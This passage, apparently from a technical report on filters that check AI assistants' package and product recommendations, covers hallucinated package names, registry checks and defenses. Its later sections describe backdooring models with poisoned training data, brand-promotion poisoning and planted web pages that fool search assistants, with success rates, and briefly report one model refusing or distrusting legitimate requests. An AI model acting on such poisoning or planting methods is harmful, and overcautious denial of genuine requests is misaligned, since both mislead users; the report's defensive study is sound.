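| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10 | 5.02 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it declined or gave no usable code for 32% of the prompts.

For Haiku, the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them, 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 were unknown and one was a spelling variant. A filter using the old checker would have wrongly rejected the import names, the existing packages and the spelling variant, which made up about 17% of everything it flagged. Nobody can register the 44 unacceptable names, so they don't belong in a study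 of slopsquatting, but a filter should still reject them because the install command would fail.

Other checkers have had similar problems. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages had inflated measured hallucination rates by up to 9.4 percentage points.

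Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector that makes the model try again when it flags a package. Their first version searched the whole answer for names and picked up ordinary English words such as "github". When a tester typed "Install requests, flask and pandas.", it reported "and" as an invented package. On partly overlapping sets of prompts, the model used up its retries on 79% of prompts at first, 57% after they fixed the extraction, and about 30% after they added a table of import names and updated the software. Changes to the classifier made little difference.

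### Blocking unlisted names as the model writes

Looking up package names after the draft can remove an invented package, but the assistant then has to find a replacement. PackMonitor (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stops the model from writing an unlisted name.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. After "pip install", PackMonitor blocks every token that can't lead to a name on the list. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, the new probability is

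$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a registry holds only four packages: trail, trailmap, tide and weather. A user asks for a package that plans hikes, and the model has written "pip install".

| Name so far | Next token | Model's probability | Can lead to a listed name? | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
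| (nothing) | trail | 0.70 | Yes | 0.875 |
| | hike | 0.20 | No | 0 |
| | t | 0.05 | Yes | 0.0625 |
| | weather | 0.05 | Yes | 0.0625 |
| trail | -tools | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| | (end of name) | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| | map | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |

The token "t" stays because "tide" and "trail" both begin with it. The name may end at "trail", which is already complete, or continue to "trailmap".

PackMonitor compiles a list of 706,618 PyPI package names into a map of permitted characters. This takes about four seconds and happens once, after which PackMonitor loads the saved map for each answer. It blocks characters the map doesn't permit only in install commands, so the model can write the rest of its answer freely.

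Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five small open models from 2023 and 2024. It reduced the share of recommended packages that were invented from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. Answers took 7% to 28% longer (0.06 to 0.58 seconds), and scores on a general programming test didn't change. Retraining one model on valid names instead left 2.7% of its recommended packages invented and cut its programming score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

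The result is zero by design because the model can't finish a name that isn't on the list. It doesn't show whether the package is right. In the toy example, the model's most likely output was "trail-tools", and that command would have failed. With that name blocked, the most likely output is "trail", which might be a tool for keeping audit logs or something an attacker uploaded. PackMonitor can therefore turn a harmless error into the installation of an unintended package. Liu and colleagues counted how many packages the models recommended but didn't measure whether those packages suited the task.

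Djire and colleagues assessed the suitability of recommended packages by comparing them with real packages whose descriptions resembled the description each request was based on. They found that a method can reduce invented names without keeping the recommendations useful. Adding registry information to the prompt reduced the rate of invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

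PackMonitor also needs access to the model's token probabilities and control over which token comes next, which an operator using a closed model usually doesn't have. Its current version covers only "pip install" commands in chat answers, so it would miss a package in a project's requirements file. An operator with full access could use a shorter list of reviewed packages, which would make the guarantee much more valuable, but the reviewers would have to keep up with every new package that users need.

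### When somebody has registered the name

As with web addresses, an existence check misses the most dangerous names, those an attacker has already registered. Spracklen and colleagues call trust in such lookups an illusion and add that attackers can write convincing documentation and build a fake project page.

Registration seems rare so far. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, people registered 25 (about 1%) within about six months. At least one of the 25 contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers may have registered some to protect the names.

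Churilov's list of names that all five models invented was public by mistake for six months, but published names were registered no more often (1 of 104) than unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). The groups were small, so the study could have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had already been used for malware. The registries had removed those packages, but npm had left placeholders for 13 of the names, and a placeholder can look like a normal package in a lookup. A filter should therefore check the registry's record as well as the status code.

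One invented package name spread widely before anyone registered it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes finding instructions to run a nonexistent npm package, react-codeshift, in 237 public code repositories. The name seems to blend two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

Eriksen traced every copy to one upload in October 2025, which contained 47 AI-written "skills", or instruction files for AI agents. Other people had copied the files, and someone had translated them into Japanese. Eriksen registered the package name in January 2026 to keep it from attackers. The empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from automatic scanners, and then one to four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but download counts don't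 identify who is downloading.

A registry lookup would have rejected react-codeshift until Eriksen registered the name, and accepted it after that. A web search would have been no better, because finding the name in 237 repositories looks like strong confirmation unless the filter detects that they all copied the same file.

### Judging a registered package

Raj and Sahu's detector checks package names in two layers. The first looks the name up on PyPI and rejects it if the lookup returns a 404. The second checks packages that exist, using ten features of the name and the registry record. In 385 runs, the detector flagged 179 packages, 90 of which were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the packages the models hallucinate exist as squatted names or low-quality lookalikes.

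That conclusion is probably too strong. Six names that Python programs use to import well-known packages, including pil, faiss and skimage, account for 54 of the 90 flags. For example, a program that uses the Pillow image library correctly contains the line "import PIL". The detector consults its table of import names only after a 404, so that an attacker can't get past the second layer by registering such a name. But because a separate package called pil exists on PyPI, correct code can trigger a warning. Raj and Sahu also say they didn't check whether each flagged package was malicious.

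It is better to treat import lines and install commands differently, as Churilov does. For example, "import PIL" is correct, but "pip install pil" names the wrong package.

The second layer turned out not to need machine learning. A rule flagged any package that had no listed maintainer or no link to GitHub, a site that hosts code. Its average F1 score was 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for the classifier. But the test sets contained only 2 to 12 hallucinated names per model, and PyPI's public interface rarely shows maintainers. An attacker can also add a GitHub link in a minute.

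Hillah and colleagues use weaker signals more cautiously. Their detector looks for packages registered in the previous 180 days that have only one release, no named author or almost no description. It assigns a 25% to 40% probability that something is wrong, based on the researchers' judgment. In their test, these signals added ten flags, all for two packages that the prompts had named. The researchers don't accuse either package of being malicious. New projects often have these traits, so the signals are a reason to ask for review but not to block a package.

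The project's own install instructions are better evidence of a package's name. For huggingface-cli, the official instructions would have given a different install name. If a tool's maker publishes an install command, the filter can copy that command instead of using the model's.

| What the filter finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Both lookups report the name absent | Withhold the command and ask for another package |
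| A lookup fails, or the two disagree | Try again, and withhold the command in the meantime |
| A malware record or a registry's placeholder | Block the package |
| The project's official site gives another install name | Substitute the official name |
| Registered after the model's training data ends, with no official page or search result naming it | Hold it for a person to review |
| The project's official site gives the same name | Release it |

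If an agent can install packages itself, these checks have to run before the install command, because a warning in the final answer would come after the package was installed.

### Products have no complete registry

For a consumer product, the filter has to compile its own record of which models exist. The maker's website is usually the best evidence that a model exists, and merchants' catalogs show where it is sold. Neither is complete, because a maker may delete old models from its site and a merchant lists only what it sells.

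The number under a barcode, called a Global Trade Item Number, helps with matching because it normally identifies one version of a product. A green tent and the same tent in gray, for example, have different numbers. The last digit is calculated from the others, so a program can catch most typing errors. But a random number has a one-in-ten chance of passing that test, so a number that appears only in the assistant's draft doesn't prove that the product exists. The filter should take the number from the maker's page and use it to find the same item in shops. Products from small workshops may not have a number.

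Without a number, the filter has to match names, and ordinary measures of similarity work badly. "Quillfell Tarn 2" differs from "Quillfell Tarn 1" by one character and from "Quillfell Tarn 2 Tent" by five, so a program that picks the closest spelling would choose the wrong tent. A large catalog also nearly always contains a similar name. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names that all five models invented were within two edits of a registered package, and stopped using edit distance because it was so uninformative.

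A safer rule compares each part of the name separately. The brand must match, allowing for spelling variants, and numbers and words such as "Pro" or "Light" must match exactly. The category must also match, or the filter will accept a "Tarn 2 groundsheet" as the tent. If two catalog entries still fit, the filter should keep both and check which one agrees with the other details in the draft.

A product missing from its maker's current catalog may be discontinued or invented. Archived catalog pages and dated reviews can show which. If a recommended tent is discontinued, for example, the assistant can say so and name its successor, but if the tent never existed, the assistant has to remove the recommendation.

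A price can be checked only if it comes with a version, a shop, a currency and a date. Many shop pages include these details and the stock status in a machine-readable form, so a program can read them without a language model. The program should read the page when the assistant answers, because the product may have sold out since the search engine saved its copy. A fake shop can publish the same kind of data, so the filter should read prices only from shops that have passed its address check.

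### How often product advice is wrong

The lack of a registry also makes product errors hard to measure. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus, recommend cars in response to 149 real Reddit requests that specified a drivetrain or transmission. Each model answered each request three times. They compared the recommended cars with US and Canadian government records and manufacturers' specifications.

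The records confirmed that 356 of the 3,129 answers met the requirement and that 34 didn't. Most of the other 2,739 couldn't be settled, often because the answer didn't identify the car's exact version or the facts were missing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus had no confirmed errors, while the small model Mistral-14B had 17 in 447 answers.

The 34 errors are a minimum, and the true error rate is unknown because the unsettled answers may contain more. The unsettled answers are a bigger problem for a filter, because releasing only confirmed recommendations would mean withholding 89% of the total, even though cars have unusually good public records.

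Headphones were much easier to check than cars: the same kind of check, applied to connection type, confirmed 795 of 924 answers and found no errors. One likely reason is that headphones with the same model name usually have the same type of connection, while a car sold under one name can have different drivetrains depending on the year, country and options. An assistant could make its advice easier to check by naming the exact version.

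These results cover one or two features and leave out prices and stock, so they can't show how accurate a shopping assistant is overall. The requests also date from 2019.

Hallak and colleagues also compared the models' recommendations with those of people who had replied on Reddit. Depending on the model and the type of product, only 15% to 27% of the models' recommendations matched any product in the replies. The rest may still have been good, because the typical request had only three to five replies and several products may suit the same person. The product lists also included some that people had mentioned only to criticize. A filter that accepted only products mentioned on the forum would therefore reject some good products and accept some bad ones.

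An assistant can also recommend a real product and describe it accurately, even though it doesn't meet the user's requirements. Hallak and colleagues give the example of a parent who needs a car with at least six seats for under $20,000. The model may record the request correctly and then search for cars with at least five seats. A five-seat car then passes unless the filter checks it against the user's message.

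### Checking the tent

Suppose the filter finds two versions of the Quillfell Tarn 2, one on the maker's website and one in an archived copy of last year's catalog.

| Detail | Assistant's draft | Current version | Last year's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeps | Two | Two | Two |
| Weight | 1.4 kg | 1.9 kg | 1.4 kg |
| Price | $289 | $319 | $289 |
| Status | For sale | In stock | Discontinued |

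The name passes the check, but the weight and price are from the discontinued version. A filter that accepted any supporting page would release the draft, and a user who bought the tent from Quillfell would receive one half a kilogram heavier than stated. If the filter used only the newest page, it would reject both figures without identifying that they were once correct or why they are now wrong.

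The date of the *Upland Kit Notes* review shows which version stayed dry. If the review appeared before the change, it isn't firm evidence about the heavier fabric. The filter can still repair the answer by giving the current weight and price, adding that the review tested the earlier version, and linking to Quillfell's own page. At 1.9 kg, though, the Tarn 2 may no longer be the light tent the user asked for, so the assistant should compare it with other tents again before recommending it.

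## Planted reviews and tampered models

The tent might exist at the stated weight and price, and the review might say what the assistant reports, but the recommendation could still be advertising. Someone with access to a model's training data can alter it to make the model favor Quillfell, and anyone else can publish pages praising the Tarn 2 and wait for the assistant to find them.

A verification filter is more likely to catch a bad recommendation caused by a tampered model than one caused by **planted content**, which means web pages written to make assistants repeat a false claim or promote a chosen item. Users see the same recommendation in both cases. If someone has tampered only with the model, a search will show that independent sources don't back the recommendation. If someone has planted the evidence, the search returns the pages that misled the assistant, and an accurate verifier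 will confirm that they say what the assistant claims.

### Models trained to promote something

In instruction tuning, assistants learn to follow instructions from a fairly small set of example questions and answers. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested what happens when someone slips advertising into that set. Between 1% and 10% of the examples had fluent, relevant answers that also mentioned McDonald's.

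The trained models then mentioned the brand in replies to unrelated questions. One put McDonald's first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies. The text scored almost as well as before on automatic measures. An invented brand, Snake Emporium, had the largest effect of the four phrases tested. The method also worked with a fixed web address. One model offered the same YouTube link as a guide to planning a date and as a recipe for Chantilly cream.

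A filter can catch errors like these without detecting the tampering itself. It can find that McDonald's isn't Swedish, that the linked page isn't a recipe, and that no independent reviewer mentions Snake Emporium.

Tampering can take very little data. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), 52 altered examples, or 0.1% of the training set, raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%. The model behaved normally on other subjects. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues trained three small open models to recommend a chosen brand whenever a topic such as fast food came up. With 200 altered examples, a fifth of the data in that round of training, this worked 94% to 96% of the time. With 10 altered examples (1%), it worked 31% to 61% of the time. Standard repair methods often left the success rate above 60%.

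*ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 tampered models for testing programs that search for the hidden trigger. An answer filter doesn't need to find the trigger, because it checks only the answer.

Outside evidence is less useful when tampering changes what a model recommends without making its claims false. If a model names one burger chain whenever somebody asks about fast food, every claim in its answers can be true, and the bias shows only across many answers. An operator could put the same shopping questions to models from several companies and look for a brand that only one model keeps recommending. The verifier should also be a different model from the assistant, since a tampered model may approve its own recommendations.

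Planted content can also end up in a model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment left on a random web page would reach the data that models first learn from. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and the usual quality filters kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, which is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one collection of this training data.

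Graf and colleagues then trained small models on data that favored one company over a rival, and their outputs favored it too. Instruction tuning afterward removed more of this effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, today's much larger assistants would keep little of it, but nobody has tested this at their size.

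### Pages written for the assistant

Publishing false pages requires no access to the model. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested this with an article on his own low-traffic website. Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and cited a contest in South Dakota. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the trick took about 20 minutes, and both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated the claim.

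A citation check would have passed that answer because the page exists, it says what the assistant reports, and no other page contradicts it. Gizmodo points out that hardly anyone had searched for the subject, which made it easy to dominate. The test therefore shows that one page can mislead an assistant about something nobody else has written about, but not that one page could change an answer about popular phones.

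China Central Television (CCTV) showed a commercial version of this tactic in its annual consumer rights broadcast on March 15, 2026. An industry insider invented a smartwatch called the Apollo-9 and promoted it with software that anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that the insider generated more than ten fake articles about the product's impossible features, and that within days two AI models ranked it highly.

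The industry calls this generative engine optimization, or GEO. It includes honest work, such as making a product page easier for an assistant to read. But CGTN (2026), which belongs to the same state media group as CCTV, reports that some firms flood major platforms with promotional articles for paying clients. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) describes warnings from Chinese regulators after the broadcast.

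Copied shops and the scam pages in the Scam2Prompt study are also planted content, but checking their addresses can expose some of them. A false review may be posted on a well-known forum whose address passes every check.

### How FORGE measures the problem

The broadcast and Germain's article each show one success. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, built a test called FORGE to measure how often assistants recommend a product that doesn't exist:

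1. They chose 225 kinds of product and service in 15 categories, from screen protectors to barbecue restaurants.
2. For each, they ran a Chinese-language web search and saved the first ten usable pages.
3. On the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one. The rest of the text, the address and the order of the pages stayed the same.
4. They gave the ten pages to 12 models and asked for five recommendations.
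5. They counted a model as fooled if the invented name appeared in its answer.

All the changes were to saved copies, so no fake brand reached the live web. With unaltered pages, none of 275 answers contained an invented name.

The fooled rate averaged 42.7%, ranging from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral-3R, a small open model. A bigger model wasn't necessarily safer, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was fooled about three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. The fake was the first recommendation in 57% of the answers that included it.

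Among the categories, restaurants had the highest rate, at 81.7%, followed by personal services (60.6%), supplements (60.0%) and skincare (56.7%). Phones and computers had the lowest, at 22.8%. Camping gear, which would include the Tarn 2, averaged 32.8%, but the rate was 0% for two models and 80% for two others.

Luo and Chen explain the pattern by how well models already know the brands. They asked six open models for recommendations without any web pages, then measured how much each pair of lists overlapped. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of brands that two models name, the overlap is

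$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Categories with more overlap tended to have lower fooled rates (correlation −0.65). A model with information about the main phone makers has grounds to discount a new name, but few models have information about the restaurants in Shenzhen, the city used in the test. Users probably rely on an assistant most in the categories where it has the least information.

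In a separate test of six open models, a single altered page ranked first fooled them in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. Lower down, the same page usually fooled them in 0% to 4% of cases, although two models reached 11% and 13% when it ranked third. The range rose to 16% to 64% with three altered pages and 44% to 100% with all ten altered. The test covered only electronics and appliances, which were among the hardest categories to attack, so one altered page about a restaurant might fool models more often.

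The first search result is also the easiest to plant. In 52% of searches, it came from a forum, blog platform or similar site where anyone can post, about twice the share at any other rank.

The fooled rate varied with the kind of page. On a smaller set of 75 products, swapping the brand name on three pages gave an average fooled rate of 38%. Adding a promotional paragraph to otherwise genuine pages gave 25%, perhaps because those pages still named the real brands. Replacing the pages with entirely synthetic reviews gave 78%.

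Models also invented praise for the fake brands. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that technical communities often recommended a fake screen protector, and DeepSeek V4 Pro called the same brand a favorite in user forums, but neither claim appeared in the altered pages. A filter that checks answers against those pages can flag the invented praise as unsupported, though it can't refute the recommendation itself.

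Letting a model reason before answering made it easier to fool. With reasoning switched off, the share of cases in which one model was fooled fell from 56.9% to 38.7%, and another's fell from 80.4% to 71.6%. But the first model was fooled in only 45.8% of cases on the same products in the main test, so part of its drop may be variation between runs. When models noticed the fake brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. Brief reasoning may lead a model to accept a page that it would reject after longer scrutiny, though difficult cases may also just produce longer reasoning.

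### Four defenses against planted pages

Luo and Chen tried four defenses. The first was a prompt that told the model to distrust unfamiliar brands unless several independent sources backed them. With this prompt, the average fooled rate rose by 10.5 percentage points.

| Model | Fooled (%) | With the skepticism prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 51 |
| o4-mini | 28 | 30 |
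| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 53 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 37 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 53 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73 | 72 |
| Ministral-3R | 74 | 73 |

They attribute this to the prompt making a model reason about a name it would otherwise have ignored. Another possibility is that the prompt rewards agreement between sources. The fake brand appears on three pages, possibly more than many real brands, so a model that follows the instruction could favor it.

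The scoring may also exaggerate the increase. Any answer containing the fake name counts as fooled, but a skeptical model might name the brand to explain why it left it out. Luo and Chen checked the fooled answers for warnings and found no genuine ones, but they checked only answers from the main test, which didn't use the skepticism prompt.

**Prior-knowledge filter.** The second defense keeps a brand only if the same model also recommends it without seeing any pages. This removed the fake brand in 95% of cases, but it also discarded 68% of the real recommendations. That loss is unsurprising, since people give an assistant web search to find things it doesn't already know, and the filter would reject these, such as a good tent from a new workshop.

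**Source-agreement filter.** The third defense keeps a brand only if enough of the ten pages mention it.

| Pages that must mention the brand | Fakes caught (%) | Real recommendations discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 49 |
| 4 | 90 | 63 |
| 5 | 91 | 74 |

If an answer has one fake and four real recommendations, requiring four supporting pages for each recommendation usually removes the fake but leaves only one or two of the real ones. Even that result depends on Luo and Chen having altered exactly three pages. A fourth would have defeated the filter, and an operator can't know how many pages an attacker has planted.

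The last defense re-ranks pages by who controls them before the model reads them. Pages from publishers and brands' own sites come first, then shops, then sites where anyone can post. Across six open models, this lowered the rate at which the models were fooled from 50.4% to 42.1% without discarding any recommendations. It corrected 219 answers but caused 106 new errors, for a net reduction in errors of about 17%.

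This test may underestimate how well re-ranking works. Luo and Chen altered the top three pages regardless of who controlled them, and only about a third were on sites that their list classed as open to anyone. Re-ranking can leave the other altered pages near the top or move them up. A real attacker would have trouble editing a newspaper's review, so re-ranking would put more of the planted pages at the bottom. However, the list covers only 63 domains and treats every other site as a shop, so it would probably have ranked Germain's personal website above the forums.

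None of the four defenses checks whether the brand exists. In FORGE the brand is always invented, so the product lookups described earlier might catch many of the fakes, at least in categories with good catalogs. The lookups would fail if an attacker built a convincing website for the manufacturer or sold a real but poor product.

The study has other limits. Luo and Chen didn't optimize their defenses, test them in combination, or search for the strongest attack. They assumed the planted pages had already reached the top of the results. The models received ten fixed pages from April 2026 and couldn't search for more.

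A smaller English version showed a similar level of risk, with average rates of 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco. But the rates for individual models differed a lot between languages. Gemini 3 Flash, the hardest to fool in Chinese, averaged 60% in English. Operators should test a model in the language its users speak.

### Assistants that search for themselves

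Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models that could run further searches. Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They asked each question without planted content and then with six kinds of planted content, and a second model judged whether the final answer endorsed the attacker's product. Attack success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

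In FORGE's main test, Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest to fool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fooled at a rate near 50%. Much of the reversal between FORGE and SearchGEO may come from the kind of page used. SearchGEO used synthetic pages, as FORGE did in one of its smaller tests. The table shows percentages for four models tested in both studies.

| Model | FORGE, brand name swapped | FORGE, synthetic pages | SearchGEO, three agreeing synthetic pages |
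|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19 | 56 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 99 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 85 | 9 |

A single robustness score would hide how results vary by model and test. Claude resists synthetic pages better than real pages with a changed name, while the reverse is true of Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek's results still differ between tests. It ran more follow-up searches than the other resistant models examined, so it may have found more legitimate pages.

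Claude often identified the planted pages as a coordinated campaign and used the other pages to answer. In a separate test on add-ons for AI agents, the same caution led it to deny that a genuine system or its add-ons were legitimate in 8 of 10 cases with no planted content. GPT-5.4-mini treated an invented add-on as real and gave the install command in all 10 cases with planted pages.

In SearchGEO, a defensive prompt did lower the attack success rate for all three models tested, for example from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The prompt told models to doubt unfamiliar names but also to take other steps, such as cross-checking sources, and the scoring counted only endorsements. Either difference could explain why FORGE's skepticism prompt did worse.

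The results for rank also differ between studies. Chen and colleagues found that a page's position had no significant effect with Gemini 3 Flash, the only model on which they tested it. FORGE tested six other models and found that the first page had the most influence. Moving a suspicious page down the list therefore may not make it harmless.

### A real product with a hidden flaw

Sellers can mislead an assistant about real products. In Wen, Liu and colleagues' *SafeGEO* (2026), the promoted products came from real shopping searches but suited the user worse than the best option, often because they failed a stated requirement. For each of 600 requests, one page controlled by the seller hid or denied the problem, while the other pages were truthful. For example, a seller might say that the cheapest plan includes a feature that the pricing page lists only under a more expensive one.

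The table shows how often the promoted product reached the top three, in percent.

| Model | Honest seller's page | Misleading page | Misleading page, reasons and citations required | Misleading page, evidence checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4 | 79.6 | 64.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1 | 78.3 | 85.8 | 39.1 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 73.2 |

These are averages over eight kinds of misleading page. The most effective kind raised Devstral's rate by 83.2 points. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, rose from 4.6% to 72.6%.

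Requiring citations made two of the three models worse, since a model can accurately cite the misleading page. Having the models list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products reduced the rate by 17.7 to 39.2 points. This helped because the truth was already on another page, and the model had to compare the two pages. This is another reason for a filter to check claims against retrieved pages the assistant didn't cite.

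Even so, the rates stayed far above normal, and this method can't help if no honest page covers the flaw. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found a similar limit in shopping agents that can make payments. One false statement about stock or a product's origins steered the agent's choice in 73.3% of trials. Checks on the transaction found nothing wrong because the purchase still matched the listing.

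### Why chatbots did better with propaganda

Chatbots did much better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. In July 2026, the American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

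On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot challenged the premise. Ordinary search results left stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones for which they appeared.

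The results probably differ from those of the shopping tests because of what else is on the web. A false story about a war attracts reporters and fact-checkers, and NewsGuard had already investigated all 15. Few people would fact-check claims about a new face cream or a journalist's record at eating hot dogs. Research by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion, found more errors when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR.

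The test was small, and Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context. Some of that context came late in the answer. Meta AI presented one false story as a French magazine's reporting and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation, so a filter that adds a warning should put it next to the claim.

The most useful answer for a filter's designer was about an online petition in Taiwan. ChatGPT said the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than from audited data. It looked for the origin of the number instead of counting how many pages repeated it.

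### Why counting sources fails

Extra sources add information only if they could have disagreed. Let $r$ be the chance that a reviewer calls a waterproof tent dry, and $q$ the chance that a reviewer says the same about a leaky one. After $n$ independent favorable reviews,

$$\text{odds that the tent is waterproof} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{r}{q}\right)^n$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.8, $q$ is 0.2 and the starting odds are even. Three independent reviews multiply the odds by 64, which makes the tent 98% likely to be waterproof. If two of the reviewers copied the first, the odds rise only fourfold, to 80%. If the seller wrote all three and would have done so for any tent, $r$ and $q$ are equal, so the probability stays at 50%. A filter that counts pages would report three sources in all three cases.

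SearchGEO suggests that models discount obvious repetition. Adding more copies of one planted source barely changed the attack's success rate with Gemini 3 Flash. But the model treated planted pages as independent when they looked like different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, and the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three.

Another kind of attack linked the pages to one another, so that a review cited an official-looking source and a forum post cited both. It had the highest average success rate, 37.2%. The links made the claim look well researched, but they all led back to the same fabricated claim. The invented package name react-codeshift spread in much the same way, though without an attacker.

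Chen and colleagues recommend tracking where evidence comes from, checking whether sources are independent and following chains of citations. They didn't test such a system, but these are the kinds of evidence that it could use:

- **Origin.** Each page should lead back to somebody who weighed, tested or bought the product. Pages that lead to the same person count once.
- **Control.** The sites should have different owners and authors, with no payment from the seller. Undisclosed sponsorship often makes this impossible to confirm.
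- **History.** A reviewer who covered other brands for years before this product appeared is harder to fake than an account created last month. Many similar articles in the same week suggest a campaign.
- **Differences.** Independent testers get slightly different weights and notice different faults. Shared misprints or unusual phrases suggest copying. But invented reviews can vary too, so differences alone prove little.

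Suppose the filter finds five pages that call the Tarn 2 waterproof.

| Page | Where its information comes from | Counts as another independent source? |
|---|---|---|
| *Upland Kit Notes* review | The reviewer's night in the tent | Yes, if Quillfell didn't pay for it |
| A "best tents" list | The *Upland Kit Notes* review | No |
| A forum post | The "best tents" list | No |
| Quillfell's product page | The maker | No |
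| A hiking club's report | A tent the club bought and used | Yes, if the club existed before the tent went on sale |

At most two of these pages provide independent evidence. If the filter confirms that both are independent, the answer can state that two testers stayed dry. If it can't establish who runs the hiking club or whether Quillfell paid for the review, the answer should attribute the claim to *Upland Kit Notes* and not suggest that reviewers agree.

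## Measuring the filter, setting its threshold and handling what fails

To measure how often a bad item gets past every check in the filter, an operator has to run whole drafts through the complete filter and compare the results with people's judgments of the same drafts. Each check's own error rate isn't enough to work this out. If the splitter drops the shop's address, for example, the address check never runs, however accurate it is.

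### Building the test set

The test needs a random sample of real questions and the assistant's draft answers. People then label every claim and recommended item as good or bad. They should work from the original drafts, since a list from the filter's own splitter would leave out whatever the splitter missed. They shouldn't see the filter's verdicts, which could sway them. They need the web pages as they stood when the assistant answered.

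The labels will contain errors too. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found so many mistakes in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies that they labeled their own test answers, using Google to check the facts. They sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false. A filter's test set should also separate "unverifiable" from "false", because they need different repairs. Automatic labels can also be wrong. Churilov found that an early package checker counted real packages as invented.

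Having two people label the same items shows how reliable the labels are, but simple agreement is misleading when bad items are rare. If two people each mark a random 5% of items as bad, they will still agree on 90.5% of them ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

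Two people who agree on 95% of these items have a kappa of only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The operator should calculate both error rates separately for each type of item. Suppose the sample contains 180 wrong weights and prices, of which the filter accepts 9, and 20 fake shops, of which it accepts 6. The overall false acceptance rate is 7.5%, but the rate for fake shops is 30%, and a fake shop does far more harm than a wrong weight or price.

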